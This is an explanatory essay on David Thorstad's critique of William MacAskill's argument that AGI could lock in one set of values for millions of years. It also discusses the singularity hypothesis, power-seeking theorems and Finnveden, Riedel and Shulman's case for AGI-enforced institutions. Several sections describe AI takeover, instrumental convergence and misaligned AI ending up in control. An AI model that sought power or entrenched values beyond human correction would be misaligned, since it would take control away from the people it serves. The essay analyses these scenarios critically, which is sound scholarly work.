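# Thorstad's critique of AGI-enabled value lock-in in What We Owe the Future

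## What does What We Owe the Future claim about AGI and lasting values?

*What We Owe the Future* is a 2022 book by William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others most. MacAskill argues for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is one of the main moral priorities of our time. Part of his case concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work humans can. He thinks AGI could fix one set of values in place for millions of years, and that people alive now can affect which set it is. David Thorstad, a philosopher who writes the blog *Reflective Altruism*, doubts both claims.

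MacAskill bases longtermism on three premises: future people count, there could be very many of them, and we can make their lives go better. If humanity lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species, and the population stays at its present size, some eighty trillion people will live in the future, or ten thousand for each person now alive. His conclusion is more modest than "strong longtermism", the view that the long-term future is the most important priority of all. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he helped to found, that he was less happy to defend the strong view in public. He guessed that society spends perhaps 0.1% of its resources on safeguarding future generations, and thought that, on either view, it should spend more for now.

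Some philosophers deny that merely possible people count, and Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, complains that MacAskill oversimplifies the matter. The dispute over AGI and values is about a different premise, that we can make future lives go better. Many effective altruists disagree with MacAskill here too. Piper, in a review also titled *What We Owe The Future*, reports that people who work on cash transfers or clean water doubt that anyone can predictably improve future people's lives, but almost never say that those people are unimportant.

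MacAskill sees two ways to help the distant future: preventing extinction or permanent collapse, and improving the values that guide whatever civilisation survives. Extinction is permanent, but values change all the time, so anyone hoping to help in the second way needs a reason to expect the change to last. The main reason given is lock-in by AGI, and Piper thinks that without it there is little longtermist case for trying to change people's values.

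### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill judges the long-term value of bringing about a state of affairs by multiplying three factors. Significance is the average value the state of affairs adds while it lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is how far it depends on a particular action, rather than coming about anyway. For example, humans hunted the glyptodont, a huge relative of the armadillo, to extinction some 12,000 years ago. The absence of glyptodonts may last until the end of the universe, so its persistence is immense. But MacAskill guesses that if one band of hunters had spared the last of them, another would have killed them later, so its contingency is low. The novel *Jane Eyre* is highly contingent, since nobody but Charlotte Brontë would have written it.

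MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, put this into symbols. Let T be the time for which the state of affairs lasts, given the action; let ΔT be the part of that time which is due to the action; and let ΔV be the value that the action adds. Then:

- significance = ΔV / ΔT
- persistence = T
- contingency = ΔT / T

The product of significance, persistence and contingency is ΔV, the quantity we wanted, because the other terms cancel. In their example, some feature of the world would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. It would have been present in the middle two periods anyway, and the action adds the first and the last. Persistence is 4, contingency is one half, and significance is 4.5, the average of 1 and 8. Their product is 9, the sum of 1 and 8. When the outcome is uncertain, they use expected values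 for V and T.

A hypothetical example shows why longtermists care so much about duration. Suppose a reform makes the world better by 2 units a year and has a contingency of 0.1. It is worth 2 × 200 × 0.1 = 40 units if it lasts 200 years, and 2 × 1,000,000 × 0.1 = 200,000 units if it lasts a million years. Raising contingency to its maximum of 1 would multiply the original 40 units by ten, whereas the longer duration multiplies them by five thousand.

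But contingency is a share of the total duration, so at 0.1 the reformer gets credit for 20 years of the reform in the short case and 100,000 years in the long one. If somebody else would have carried out the same reform 20 years later, the contingency over a million years is only 0.00002, and the reform is worth 40 units, as in the short case. Great persistence therefore yields great value only if the world without the action would also have stayed different for a very long time, or if there was a real chance that it would have. Plant raises a similar doubt about the abolition of slavery, MacAskill's main historical example.

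If lock-in stopped values from changing on some date, a reform that would otherwise have arrived 20 years later would never arrive.

### History as molten glass

MacAskill compares history to molten glass. People can blow the glass into many shapes while it is hot, but then it cools and sets, and the result may be beautiful or deformed. He calls this pattern "early plasticity, later rigidity". His example is ancient China, where Confucians competed with several other schools during the Hundred Schools of Thought period. By the Song dynasty, more than a thousand years later, ideological change was still possible but much more difficult. He thinks the whole world is now in its own Hundred Schools period, with many moral outlooks competing and no winner yet.

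Part of MacAskill's evidence that the present is unusual is economic. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another ten thousand years, it would end up 10⁸⁶ times its present size, but there are fewer than 10⁶⁷ atoms within ten thousand light years of Earth. Growth near the current rate must therefore stop within some thousands of years. That seems right, but a limit on economic output doesn't show that moral views are unusually easy to shape today, or that they will harden when growth slows. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that MacAskill never offers a measure of social plasticity, and that elsewhere in the book he describes modern culture as homogeneous, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the world's values are still unsettled.

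The extreme case of cooling is value lock-in. MacAskill defines it (p. 78) as an event that makes one value system, or one set of value systems, persist for an extremely long time. The term also covers the resulting state, in which a civilisation's governing values have stopped changing. Under this definition, the values need not be bad or uniform, and AI need not be involved. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* lists a world government and the early settlement of space among the routes that worry MacAskill, since the first settlers might set the rules for everyone after them.

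### Why AGI is the key technology

MacAskill's argument about AGI starts from the fact that people can copy software exactly, so an AGI could outlast the machine it runs on. It could also preserve values more faithfully than anything before it. Parents and schools pass values on imperfectly, and readers of a founding text can argue for centuries about what it means. On page 79, MacAskill says that writing gave ideas influence over thousands of years and that AI could extend this to millions.

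An AGI also need not die, because software does not age and its owners can keep back-ups and run as many copies as they have hardware for. A dictator eventually dies, and the successor may want something else.

The book gives several possibilities for whose values would last, which Hanson (2022) quotes at length in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. A person or group could build AGI agents whose goals closely match their own. Someone could hard-code a goal by specifying in detail what the future should look like and making sure that the AGI works towards it. People might "upload" themselves, running their own minds as software, and so gain the same immortality. Or AI systems might take control and pursue goals that nobody chose for them.

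According to Piper, MacAskill puts the chance that humans lose control to AI this century at around 3%, well below most longtermists' estimates. He thinks people are more likely to learn how to set an AI's goals and then set them by the parochial standards of the twenty-first century. The disagreement matters for whether to work on improving human values. Someone who expects AI to escape human control has little reason to do so, because the AI would not act on those values.

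Durable values would still need power behind them, and MacAskill argues that AGI could supply it by speeding up technological progress. If AGI can do research, progress no longer has to wait for human researchers, and he told 80,000 Hours that the equivalent of thousands of years of advances might arrive within our lifetimes. Whoever controlled such systems could pull far ahead of everyone else. MacAskill compares this to the East India Company, a private firm that in effect ruled large parts of India. A country or company with such a lead could impose its values on the world, and he regards conquest as perhaps the most likely way for one value system to become dominant. Without rivals, the winning ideology would no longer face one of the main forces that have overturned ruling ideologies in the past, and it could in principle last as long as civilisation.

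Much of the argument depends on that last step. Exact copying and freedom from ageing might let a single AGI keep its goals, but values would still compete in a world of many undying AGIs with different goals, and Hanson finds such a world easy to imagine. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, provides the technical case that AGI could hold a whole society to fixed goals; the book does not.

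In 2022, MacAskill was cautious about when AGI would arrive. Schliesser notes that he put the chance of AGI within fifty years at no lower than 10% (p. 91). But by the time he returned to the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, he had reoriented his work around AGI.

### What MacAskill recommends

MacAskill would rather prevent lock-in than rush to lock in good values. In a passage quoted by Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, he says that if lock-in is coming regardless, we should push for values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory", but that it would be better still to remove the risk of lock-in altogether, and to do so transparently. Removing the risk would keep today's moral mistakes from becoming permanent. Doing so transparently would also take away the motive to race to AGI, skimping on safety or resorting to force along the way, because everyone would know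 that getting there first would not let them lock in their values.

MacAskill's practical advice is to delay lock-in and keep options open. Hyde (2023), in another review titled *What We Owe the Future*, reports that MacAskill would accept slower progress in AI and space settlement to avoid lock-in. He favours political experiments, including charter cities (new cities with their own laws), along with free speech and fairly free migration, so that people can leave bad societies for better ones. He does not trust unregulated competition between cultures to select the morally best, since a society can win by having more children or a stronger army. He also raises the idea of international norms, modelled on antitrust law, to stop any one country from becoming too populous.

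MacAskill's ideal is what he calls the long reflection, a stable period lasting many centuries if necessary, in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and can work out what a flourishing society would be before it does anything irreversible. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called moral argument's influence on what people believe "a weak force, unfortunately", and presented the long reflection as a way to let reason, empathy and debate guide which values we end up with.

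MacAskill acknowledges a tension in the plan, which he calls the lock-in paradox. To prevent a thorough lock-in of values, we must lock in some institutions and ideas, such as free speech. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, points out that openness is itself a contested value which future people may regret, although he thinks it is the most prudent choice. Hanson is more worried, because any authority strong enough to protect a long reflection, or to hold back competition between nations, might be strong enough to freeze values itself. He says that MacAskill does not consider this danger. This is a serious objection to the more centralised proposals, such as the population norms, but it has much less force against free speech or charter cities, which disperse power.

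### Three claims to keep apart

The argument contains three claims, and a reader could accept some without the others. One is that lock-in by AGI is possible. This claim concerns what technology and power could achieve, and it bears on persistence.

*What We Owe the Future* also claims that lock-in may come soon. If AGI were five centuries away, values might well be locked in for a million years when it arrived, but people alive then, rather than people today, would probably be best placed to influence them.

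MacAskill's argument also requires that people today can improve the outcome, not just influence it. A campaign could permanently change the values that AGI preserves while leaving the campaigners unable to tell whether they had made the future better or worse. Philosophers call this cluelessness, which means having no good grounds for judging whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance.

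MacAskill concedes some of the difficulty of knowing how to improve the distant future. Plant cites his remark, on page 225, that a person in 1500 who wanted to improve today's world would have had little idea what to do. MacAskill recommends taking actions that look good on a wide range of assumptions, preserving options, and learning more before committing to anything irreversible. This advice helps only if we can tell which actions preserve options over the very long run.

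## What does Thorstad object to?

Thorstad teaches philosophy at Vanderbilt University and previously worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a centre for research on how to do the most good. In December 2022 he announced a blog about effective altruism called the *Ineffective Altruism Blog*. He later renamed it *Reflective Altruism* because the old title made readers doubt that the blog was serious.

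Thorstad shares much of MacAskill's moral outlook. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2023) says he accepts or is sympathetic to several views, including consequentialism (the right act is the one with the best consequences), totalism (a population is better the more well-being it contains in total) and fanaticism (a tiny chance of something good enough can outweigh a certain but smaller good). He disagrees with the many philosophers who think these views lead almost inevitably to longtermism, because he doubts the empirical claims that longtermists add to them. Of MacAskill's three premises, he therefore mainly disputes the one that we can make future lives go better.

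### Three reviews of the book

Thorstad's series "Academics review What we owe the future" discusses one review per post. By the end of 2024, it had covered reviews by the philosophers Kieran Setiya, Richard Chappell and Regina Rini, and Thorstad had paused it, partly because few of the later reviews impressed him. He doesn't list AGI lock-in among the topics of any of the three posts, though some of the topics he lists bear on it.

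Setiya's *The New Moral Mathematics* begins with the longtermist calculation that if humanity lasts a million years at a tenth of its present population, eight trillion people are still to come. Cutting the risk of early extinction by one in a million would then save eight million lives in expectation, so a utilitarian should choose it over saving a million people today. Setiya doubts that future people matter in this way. Thorstad's post focuses on the principle behind this doubt, the intuition of neutrality, according to which bringing a happy person into existence does not in itself make the world better.

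A City Journal essay on the book and its reviews reports that Setiya's view implies a disaster that killed 99% of people would be almost as bad as one that killed everyone. MacAskill thinks extinction would be far worse because of all the people who would never live. The essay sides with MacAskill and asks how adding something good, with nothing bad attached, could fail to be an improvement.

Even if neutrality is correct, it does little to weaken the argument about lock-in. Someone who thinks that adding people is neutral can still prefer a future in which ten billion people are free to one in which ten billion people live under a permanent tyranny. Different individuals would be born in each future, so the free one would not be better *for* anyone in particular, but few philosophers conclude that the choice doesn't matter. If neutrality weakens the case for preventing extinction but not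 the argument about lock-in, then improving lasting values becomes more important by comparison. Thorstad is sympathetic to totalism, so he has little reason to rely on neutrality himself.

Setiya also holds that morality "rests on our common humanity, which AI cannot share". If that is true, we could not avoid locking in our own mistakes by asking an AGI to work out the correct values and then adopting its answer.

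Chappell (2022), in *Review of What We Owe the Future*, is much friendlier. Chappell finds the case for longtermism compelling, and the two main reasons for it are the danger of extinction and the danger of settling too early on harmful or incomplete values. Thorstad's post covers the value of future people, existential risk, and how far longtermism depends on total utilitarianism. Chappell also thinks that small actions can be worth taking even when we are very uncertain. This seems right when we know whether an action helps or harms and are unsure only how much. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing a million-year tyranny is worth having if the same action isn't just as likely to cause one.

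That proviso is the problem of cluelessness, which Thorstad discusses in his post on Rini. In the *Times Literary Supplement*, Rini called the book's reasoning "actuarial science fiction" and the book itself "more clever than wise". Thorstad's post also discusses demandingness, the complaint that a moral theory requires too much of people, and the inscrutability of existential risk.

A City Journal essay responds to critics who say that nobody can predict the distant future. It argues that almost every political project depends on predictions, so the difficulty is not special to MacAskill, and that some broad predictions are easy, such as that an asteroid strike would make extinction more likely. But nobody doubts that deflecting an asteroid would help, and the essay concedes that values are a harder case. An engineer can prove to a sceptic that a machine works, but visitors from the future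 would struggle to prove to us that their morals were better than ours. The essay complains that MacAskill treats moral progress as though it worked like scientific progress.

Thorstad describes a "regression to the inscrutable", in which concern moves from dangers that scientists can study to dangers that are harder to check. His main contrast is climate change. The philosopher Toby Ord had estimated the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad examined crop failure, heat stress, sea-level rise, tipping points and runaway warming in turn, and concluded that large estimates of the near-term risk had no credible scientific basis. AGI lock-in can't be checked this way, because nobody has seen an AGI hold a society to fixed values. But poor evidence is a reason to be very uncertain, and doesn't by itself justify a very low probability.

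### Doubts about runaway AI growth

Thorstad says he mainly writes academic papers and uses his blog for outreach. Two of the papers bear directly on what MacAskill says about AGI, though neither is a commentary on the book.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad disputes the claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The usual argument is that once people build an AI that designs AI better than they do, it will design an even better one, and so on.

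How much an AI can gain by improving itself depends heavily on the size of each step. Suppose each generation of AI is 10% more capable than the last. Capability then grows about elevenfold in 25 generations and nearly 14,000-fold in 100. But if the first step is 10% and each later step is half the size of the one before (5%, then 2.5%, and so on), the AI can keep improving itself forever without ever getting more than about 21% above where it started.

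Thorstad gives several reasons to expect each improvement in AI to be smaller than the last. Good ideas become harder to find because researchers pick the easy ones first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling chip density at the usual rate took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research also has bottlenecks. If it needs ideas, chips and experiments, then an AI that thinks faster will soon be held back by the chips and experiments. There are physical limits too, since engineers cannot shrink transistors below the size of atoms. Finally, performance has grown more slowly than hardware. Computing power grew exponentially for decades, while the ratings of chess programs rose in roughly a straight line.

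The chess example is weaker than it looks. On the Elo rating scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. There is no agreed unit for "intelligence", and whether it has grown slowly or explosively depends on which unit is used.

Thorstad adds a point about the burden of proof, which is that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He then considers two philosophers who have tried to supply an argument for the hypothesis. David Chalmers relies on a proportionality thesis, according to which a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. This would keep the steps at 10%, but it would have to remain true at levels of intelligence far beyond any that we have observed. Nick Bostrom writes the rate of progress as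 a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. When an AI does the work, optimisation power rises with the AI's ability. But if the AI becomes ten times as capable while further improvement becomes twenty times as hard, progress slows to half its earlier speed. Thorstad thinks neither philosopher overcomes his reasons for doubt.

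### Doubts about power-seeking

The other paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, is about whether AI systems would try to take control. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals would seek some of the same things as means to those goals, such as resources, influence and continued existence. If so, an AI could be dangerous even if no one gave it a malicious goal.

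A toy example shows why the thesis is attractive. An agent must choose between a door that leads to one room and a door that leads to three. If we pick its favourite room at random from the four, it will choose the second door three times out of four. Some researchers have proved theorems showing that, in certain formal settings, the best policy for most goals keeps more options open. Thorstad argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. The toy example alone does not show that an AI would cause a catastrophe, because developers do not pick an AI's goals at random, and an agent can keep its own options open without taking away anybody else's.

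Thorstad concludes that the theorems do not show that a wide variety of AI systems would seek power in the way the argument for existential risk requires. It is easy to accept that power would help with many goals, but the argument depends on AI systems actually pursuing power, and so much of it that humanity permanently loses control. An AI that runs a shop might do better with a bigger budget, but it doesn't follow that it would steal to get one.

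Many longtermists regard preventing an AI takeover as one of the best ways to protect the distant future. If a takeover is less likely than they think, work to prevent it is less valuable.

### Does lock-in need either claim?

In the cases that worry MacAskill most, people stay in control and use AGI to entrench their own values, so lock-in doesn't require AI that seeks power. For example, a ruling party with AI systems about as capable as its human officials could run millions of copies as police, censors and judges. The copies would have to be obedient, but they wouldn't need exceptional intelligence or goals of their own.

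Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking could make MacAskill's concern with values more important relative to other work on AI, since human values matter most if AI stays under human control. MacAskill also thinks the chance of losing control is low, which puts him closer to Thorstad on this question than most longtermists are.

Lock-in does not need an intelligence explosion either. The central claim of *AGI and Lock-in* is that AGI alone would enable people to build long-lived institutions to pursue any of a wide variety of goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject both the view that the long-run future is already settled and the view that it will always stay open. They think that some of its most important features could become settled "relatively soon", by which they mean soon compared with the trillions of years that life might last. Their claim is consistent with AGI taking three centuries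 to arrive.

Speed matters more to MacAskill, because he needs a reason to act now and because he expects very fast technological progress to let one group pull far ahead. The bottlenecks Thorstad describes are a good reason to doubt that one group would get so far ahead. If progress has to wait for factories and experiments, rivals have time to copy the leader's technology or form an alliance against it, which makes conquest less likely.

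Lock-in could also happen more slowly, however. Several powers could each freeze the values of their own territory, or agree on a joint settlement and use AGI to enforce it. MacAskill's definition covers both cases, since it allows for a set of value systems as well as a single one. So the singularity paper casts doubt on sudden global domination, and to some extent on the claim that lock-in may come soon, but it has little bearing on whether lock-in is possible.

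### How far could AI speed up research?

Thorstad's point that ideas become harder to find is much weaker if AI systems can do the research themselves. Each doubling of chip density needed more researchers, but density kept doubling for decades because the industry hired them. A laboratory could add AI researchers much faster by running more copies, so progress may accelerate even if ideas keep getting harder to find.

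Bottlenecks are a better objection. If a laboratory spends 60% of its time on thinking and programming and 40% on waiting for experiments, AI that made the thinking and programming instantaneous would make the laboratory only 2.5 times as fast. If better experimental design also halved the waiting, it would be five times as fast. That is a large gain and would make AGI arrive considerably sooner, but it is far short of the sustained growth, over many rounds, that the singularity hypothesis requires. Further improvements in experimental design would cut the waiting again, but they would not provide more chip factories or power stations.

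A limited acceleration of this kind might be enough for MacAskill's argument. He needs AGI to arrive early enough for people alive now to influence what it preserves, which doesn't require AI to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

### *Beyond Longtermism*

Thorstad's case rests on these doubts together rather than on any one of them. In a planned book, *Beyond Longtermism*, he intends to combine many modest, overlapping challenges and to persuade even readers who share his moral views. Some of the material comes from papers on existential risk in general. He argues, for example, that a catastrophe averted this century may happen in a later one, and that money spent on the distant future could do a great deal for people alive today. *David Thorstad*, a 2025 interview on the podcast *Bio(un)ethical*, covers another challenge, population dynamics. Longtermists often multiply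 the value of survival by an enormous future population, and Thorstad objects that they pay too little attention to how populations grow and shrink.

Several modest doubts can add up to a large one. A hypothetical reform worth 200,000 units if it lasted a million years might be worth only 40 if it lasted 200. If there are five independent reasons for doubt, and each reduces the million-year figure to a tenth, only 2 units remain, and the reformer would do better to think about the next 200 years.

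This calculation assumes that the five doubts are independent, but the challenges in Thorstad's book are supposed to overlap. Someone who expects values to drift back within a few centuries has already discounted most of the million-year benefit, and should not discount it again because the future is hard to predict. If the five doubts amounted to only two independent ones, the reform would still be worth 2,000 units, fifty times its value over 200 years.

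## Could AGI keep one set of values in force for a million years?

Values have always drifted, so people expect them to keep drifting, but no past regime had AGI to enforce its values. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove most of the causes of drift. MacAskill cites their work in the book. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, he still calls *AGI and Lock-in* the best discussion of the subject.

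Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an AGI-run institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Their claim is about feasibility, and they say little about whether anyone would want to set up such an institution.

### How an institution could last

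The founders would first have to record their values. A written constitution is short, and later readers must guess how the founders would have applied it to unforeseen cases. With AGI, the founders could preserve a whole mind, either artificial or emulated from a human brain, and their successors could ask it to rule on each new case. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Digital error correction, which uses extra information to detect and repair damaged data, would keep the record exact. If copies were kept in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate campaign could destroy them all.

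The institution would also need staff to carry out those values. Human officials want status, sex and survival as well as what their employer wants, but AGI systems could do all the work without these distractions.

But those systems would have to keep learning, and learning might change their values. Humans seem to store their values in the same habits and intuitions as everything else they know, and AGI might do so too. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies. The institution could start a fresh copy of the original AGI for each important decision, or brief several copies differently and have them debate. It could frequently reset the systems that do routine work. It could also put questions to many AI systems and follow the majority.

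Suppose each of five AI judges has a 1% chance of ruling wrongly. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about once in 100,000 cases. But voting gives no protection if all five share a flaw or face an argument that would mislead any of them. Finnveden and colleagues recommend voting only against effectively random drift. For systematic errors, they rely on testing and on tools for reading an AI's thoughts. As a last resort, the institution could keep its systems away from whatever destabilizes them. It could even halt philosophy or all technological progress, though it might then be stuck on Earth when the planet becomes uninhabitable. They conclude that an institution could "more likely than not" get rid of almost all internal drift, which is fairly modest confidence for such an important step in the argument.

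The remaining threats are disasters and enemies. Most natural catastrophes that could threaten civilisation would do so by filling the air with dust that blocked the sun for a few years, and AI systems with another source of energy could wait until the air cleared. To guard against revolt, a dominant institution could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else. It would then need only enough surveillance to stop people from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or escaping into space.

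Finnveden and colleagues make an exception for moral philosophy. If careful reflection leads everyone to similar conclusions, only institutions that refused to reflect could keep different values.

### Can anyone check what an AGI values?

All of this assumes that the founders can give an AGI the values they intend. Finnveden and colleagues admit that nobody knows how yet, but suspect that enough time and effort would solve the problem.

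Outsiders would have even less evidence than the developers. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed what the AI company Anthropic had written about misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, without examining the models themselves.

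Deliberate lock-in of chosen values is harder than it looks if developers cannot confidently verify what a model values, because a ruler who cannot tell whether an AGI shares his values has good reason not to give it an army. But he might hand over power anyway because he mistakenly believed the AGI was loyal, and the AGI could then use the same back-ups and surveillance to preserve goals that nobody chose. Finnveden and colleagues think that if people keep building more capable AI without solving this problem, misaligned AI may well end up ruling the world.

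### Hanson on takeover and selection

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson complains that MacAskill mixes up two processes. One is takeover, in which an undying power with stable values conquers the world and forbids change. The other is selection, in which nobody is in charge and competition continues until the fittest values have crowded out the rest.

The distinction matters because MacAskill's argument requires values to be contingent as well as persistent. Values that win by selection might last a very long time, but they would probably have won whatever anyone did today. People now can make a lasting difference only if somebody takes over, if people restrain the competition, or if values have little effect on who wins. Finnveden and colleagues think the last condition is plausible, because AGI systems with very different final goals might be equally good at gathering resources and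 defending themselves.

Hanson also denies that immortality makes values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members and still change their values, and old software "consistently rots" although it never ages. Finnveden and colleagues can accept most of this, since their institution relies on resets and supervision as well as immortality, whereas a city can't be compared with or reset to an earlier copy. The comparison with software is a more serious problem for their argument. Old programs often fail because the machines and programs around them have changed, and an AGI restored after 100,000 years would have to judge a world very unlike the one in which its developers tested it.

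Competition could also end without a takeover. MacAskill suggests that defence might become and remain much easier than attack, letting several powers each keep what they had. Attackers eventually found ways to overcome castles and trenches, but at "technological maturity", when people have discovered nearly everything they can, nobody would come up with a new weapon. This seems possible, though we have no way of knowing whether the final set of weapons would favour the defender.

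Hanson argues that even a power that ruled the Earth would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues also make an exception for aliens. A billion years is a thousand times longer than a million, so this objection counts only against the claim that lock-in could last forever.

### Schliesser on technology and politics

Schliesser objects that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in, although technology can serve competing values. Writing preserved old ideas, but it also led to a great many new ones, and rival armies use the same weapons. Schliesser would look instead at the institutions that keep a culture diverse. He points out that the Hundred Schools period was also the Warring States period, and thinks the absence of an empire was good for pluralism.

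Finnveden and colleagues agree that AGI could serve almost any values, and their argument depends on this claim. AGI would give its controllers the means to preserve a set of values, and politics would determine who controlled it. Schliesser is right that MacAskill needs to say more about the politics. If many groups had AGI and none could dominate, the technology might preserve a diversity of values.

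Schliesser also objects to the condition that most of the great powers agree. He calls it utopian to expect near world peace while climate change puts countries under growing stress. But Finnveden and colleagues present agreement as one way lock-in could be feasible, and conquest could also produce a dominant power. Lock-in within one country and treaties enforced by AGI require neither such broad agreement nor conquest, though MacAskill says a treaty would work only if each side could verify what the other's systems were built to do. These cases are politically more realistic, but a regime with powerful rivals is less secure than the dominant institution in *AGI and Lock-in*.

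### A small risk, ten thousand times over

A regime might survive every threat for centuries and still have little chance of lasting a million years, because the risk accumulates. Thorstad (2023) makes this point about human extinction in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. If the risk of extinction in each century is r, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ.

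Thorstad thinks longtermists are wrong to concentrate on cumulative risk. Nick Bostrom calculated that the Earth could hold 10¹⁶ future lives over the next billion years, so cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. This cut is larger than it sounds. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, extinction risk would have to average less than about two in a million per century, and many longtermists put the risk this century at 15–20%.

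Thorstad doesn't apply the formula to lock-in, but it works just as well for a regime that enforces one set of values. A million years is 10,000 centuries.

| Chance that the regime ends in any given century | Chance that it lasts a million years |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 2 in 10⁴⁴ |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.01% | about 37% |
| 0.001% | about 90% |

If the regime had a 1% chance of ending each century, it would still last about 10,000 years on average, roughly twice as long as recorded history. That would be a catastrophe if its values were bad, but it is a hundredth of the duration MacAskill has in mind.

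Thorstad also accuses longtermists of ignoring background risk. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that spending $250 billion to make a biological catastrophe 1% less likely would cost between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved, on the most favourable of their three models. If the total risk of extinction is 20% a century, Thorstad calculates, the cost rises to between $50 and $200, because people who escape one catastrophe will probably soon meet another. Background risk would also limit how long a regime lasts. Suppose value drift and revolt each have a 0.5% chance of ending it in any century. Perfect protection against drift would only double its expected life, from about 10,000 years to about 20,000. To last a million years, the regime would have to control every kind of failure.

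The third mistake is neglecting population dynamics. Thorstad cites projections in which low birth rates leave only twenty or thirty billion people to be born. If so, a permanent tyranny would have far fewer victims than longtermists usually assume. But a regime with AGI might create digital minds, and Thorstad accepts that digital populations could grow much larger than human ones.

### Could the regime make itself safe?

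The survival figures assume a constant risk, but a stable AGI regime would presumably work to reduce it. Longtermists make a similar claim about extinction, called the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad argues that if existential risk is high now, longtermists need this hypothesis to show that reducing that risk has astronomical value. He doubts that greater wisdom, greater wealth or settling nearby planets would make us safe enough. Every generation would have to keep the risk low, and none can punish its descendants for failing to. An AGI institution might solve that problem by acting as the same enforcer in every century.

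MacAskill describes how a regime could last that long through "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are secure for 10 years use the time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Seventeen such stages add up to more than a million years. If each stage has a 90% chance of success, the regime has about a 17% chance of getting through all of them. If each has a 50% chance, the regime's chance is about one in 130,000. These chances are far higher than 2 in 10⁴⁴ because the regime runs the same risk in its last stage, which lasts over 600,000 years, as in its first decade.

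If MacAskill only stipulates that each period of security makes a longer one possible, he assumes what he has to show. Finnveden and colleagues do better, since they list the ways an institution might fail and offer a remedy for each. They make a good case that million-year lock-in is possible, but they give much less reason to think that a real regime would get its risk of failure down to 0.01% a century. To be 95% confident of that from a track record alone, we would need to see about 30,000 centuries without a failure. The argument also starts with an institution that already has loyal AGI and no serious rivals, and a sceptic may doubt that anyone will ever be in that position.

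Still, this arithmetic is a reason to dismiss million-year lock-in only if we are almost certain that the risk to the regime will stay high. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that we should give some real probability to extinction risk falling almost to zero, and that even a low probability of this gives survival enormous expected value. The same reasoning applies to a regime. If there is a 90% chance that its risk of collapse is 1% a century and a 10% chance that the risk is 0.001%, the regime has about a 9% chance of lasting a million years, nearly all of it from the low-risk case.

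### From lock-in to path-dependence

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse make lock-in part of a broader argument about rapid change. They argue that AI could soon drive a century of technological progress in under ten years, and that human decisions would not speed up to match. They calculate that if the twentieth century had gone ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Their list of "grand challenges" includes value lock-in, AI takeover, concentration of power and the ownership of resources in space. The faster timeline makes lock-in more urgent, but it also makes MacAskill's case depend more on the explosive growth that Thorstad doubts.

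In the Forethought essay, MacAskill uses persistent path-dependence, rather than lock-in, as his central concept. "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, but in many of the cases that worry him, the people in power could change course and never do. An event is persistently path-dependent if it could easily have gone differently, if its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if it predictably changes the expected value of the future. He gives the example of whether the United States or China dominates the world after superintelligence. Which country wins could still matter even if its system of government might later change beyond recognition.

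MacAskill lists seven mechanisms:

| Mechanism | How it could make early events matter |
|---|---|
| AGI-based institutions | AGI enforces a constitution or treaty indefinitely |
| Immortality | The same people stay in power |
| Design of new beings | People choose the preferences of AI systems, and perhaps of their children |
| Self-modification | People make their own convictions unshakeable |
| Extreme technological progress | Few new inventions or unforeseen events upset the existing order |
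| Concentration of power | Rulers face little outside competition |
| Defence-dominance | The first owners of territory can keep it |

Some of these would work without much repression. A dictator who could design the population to approve of the regime would not need to watch for signs of revolt. Defence-dominance might matter most in space. MacAskill thinks that a few minutes or hours of the sun's energy would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the other galaxies within reach. Whichever groups were powerful then could claim nearly everything.

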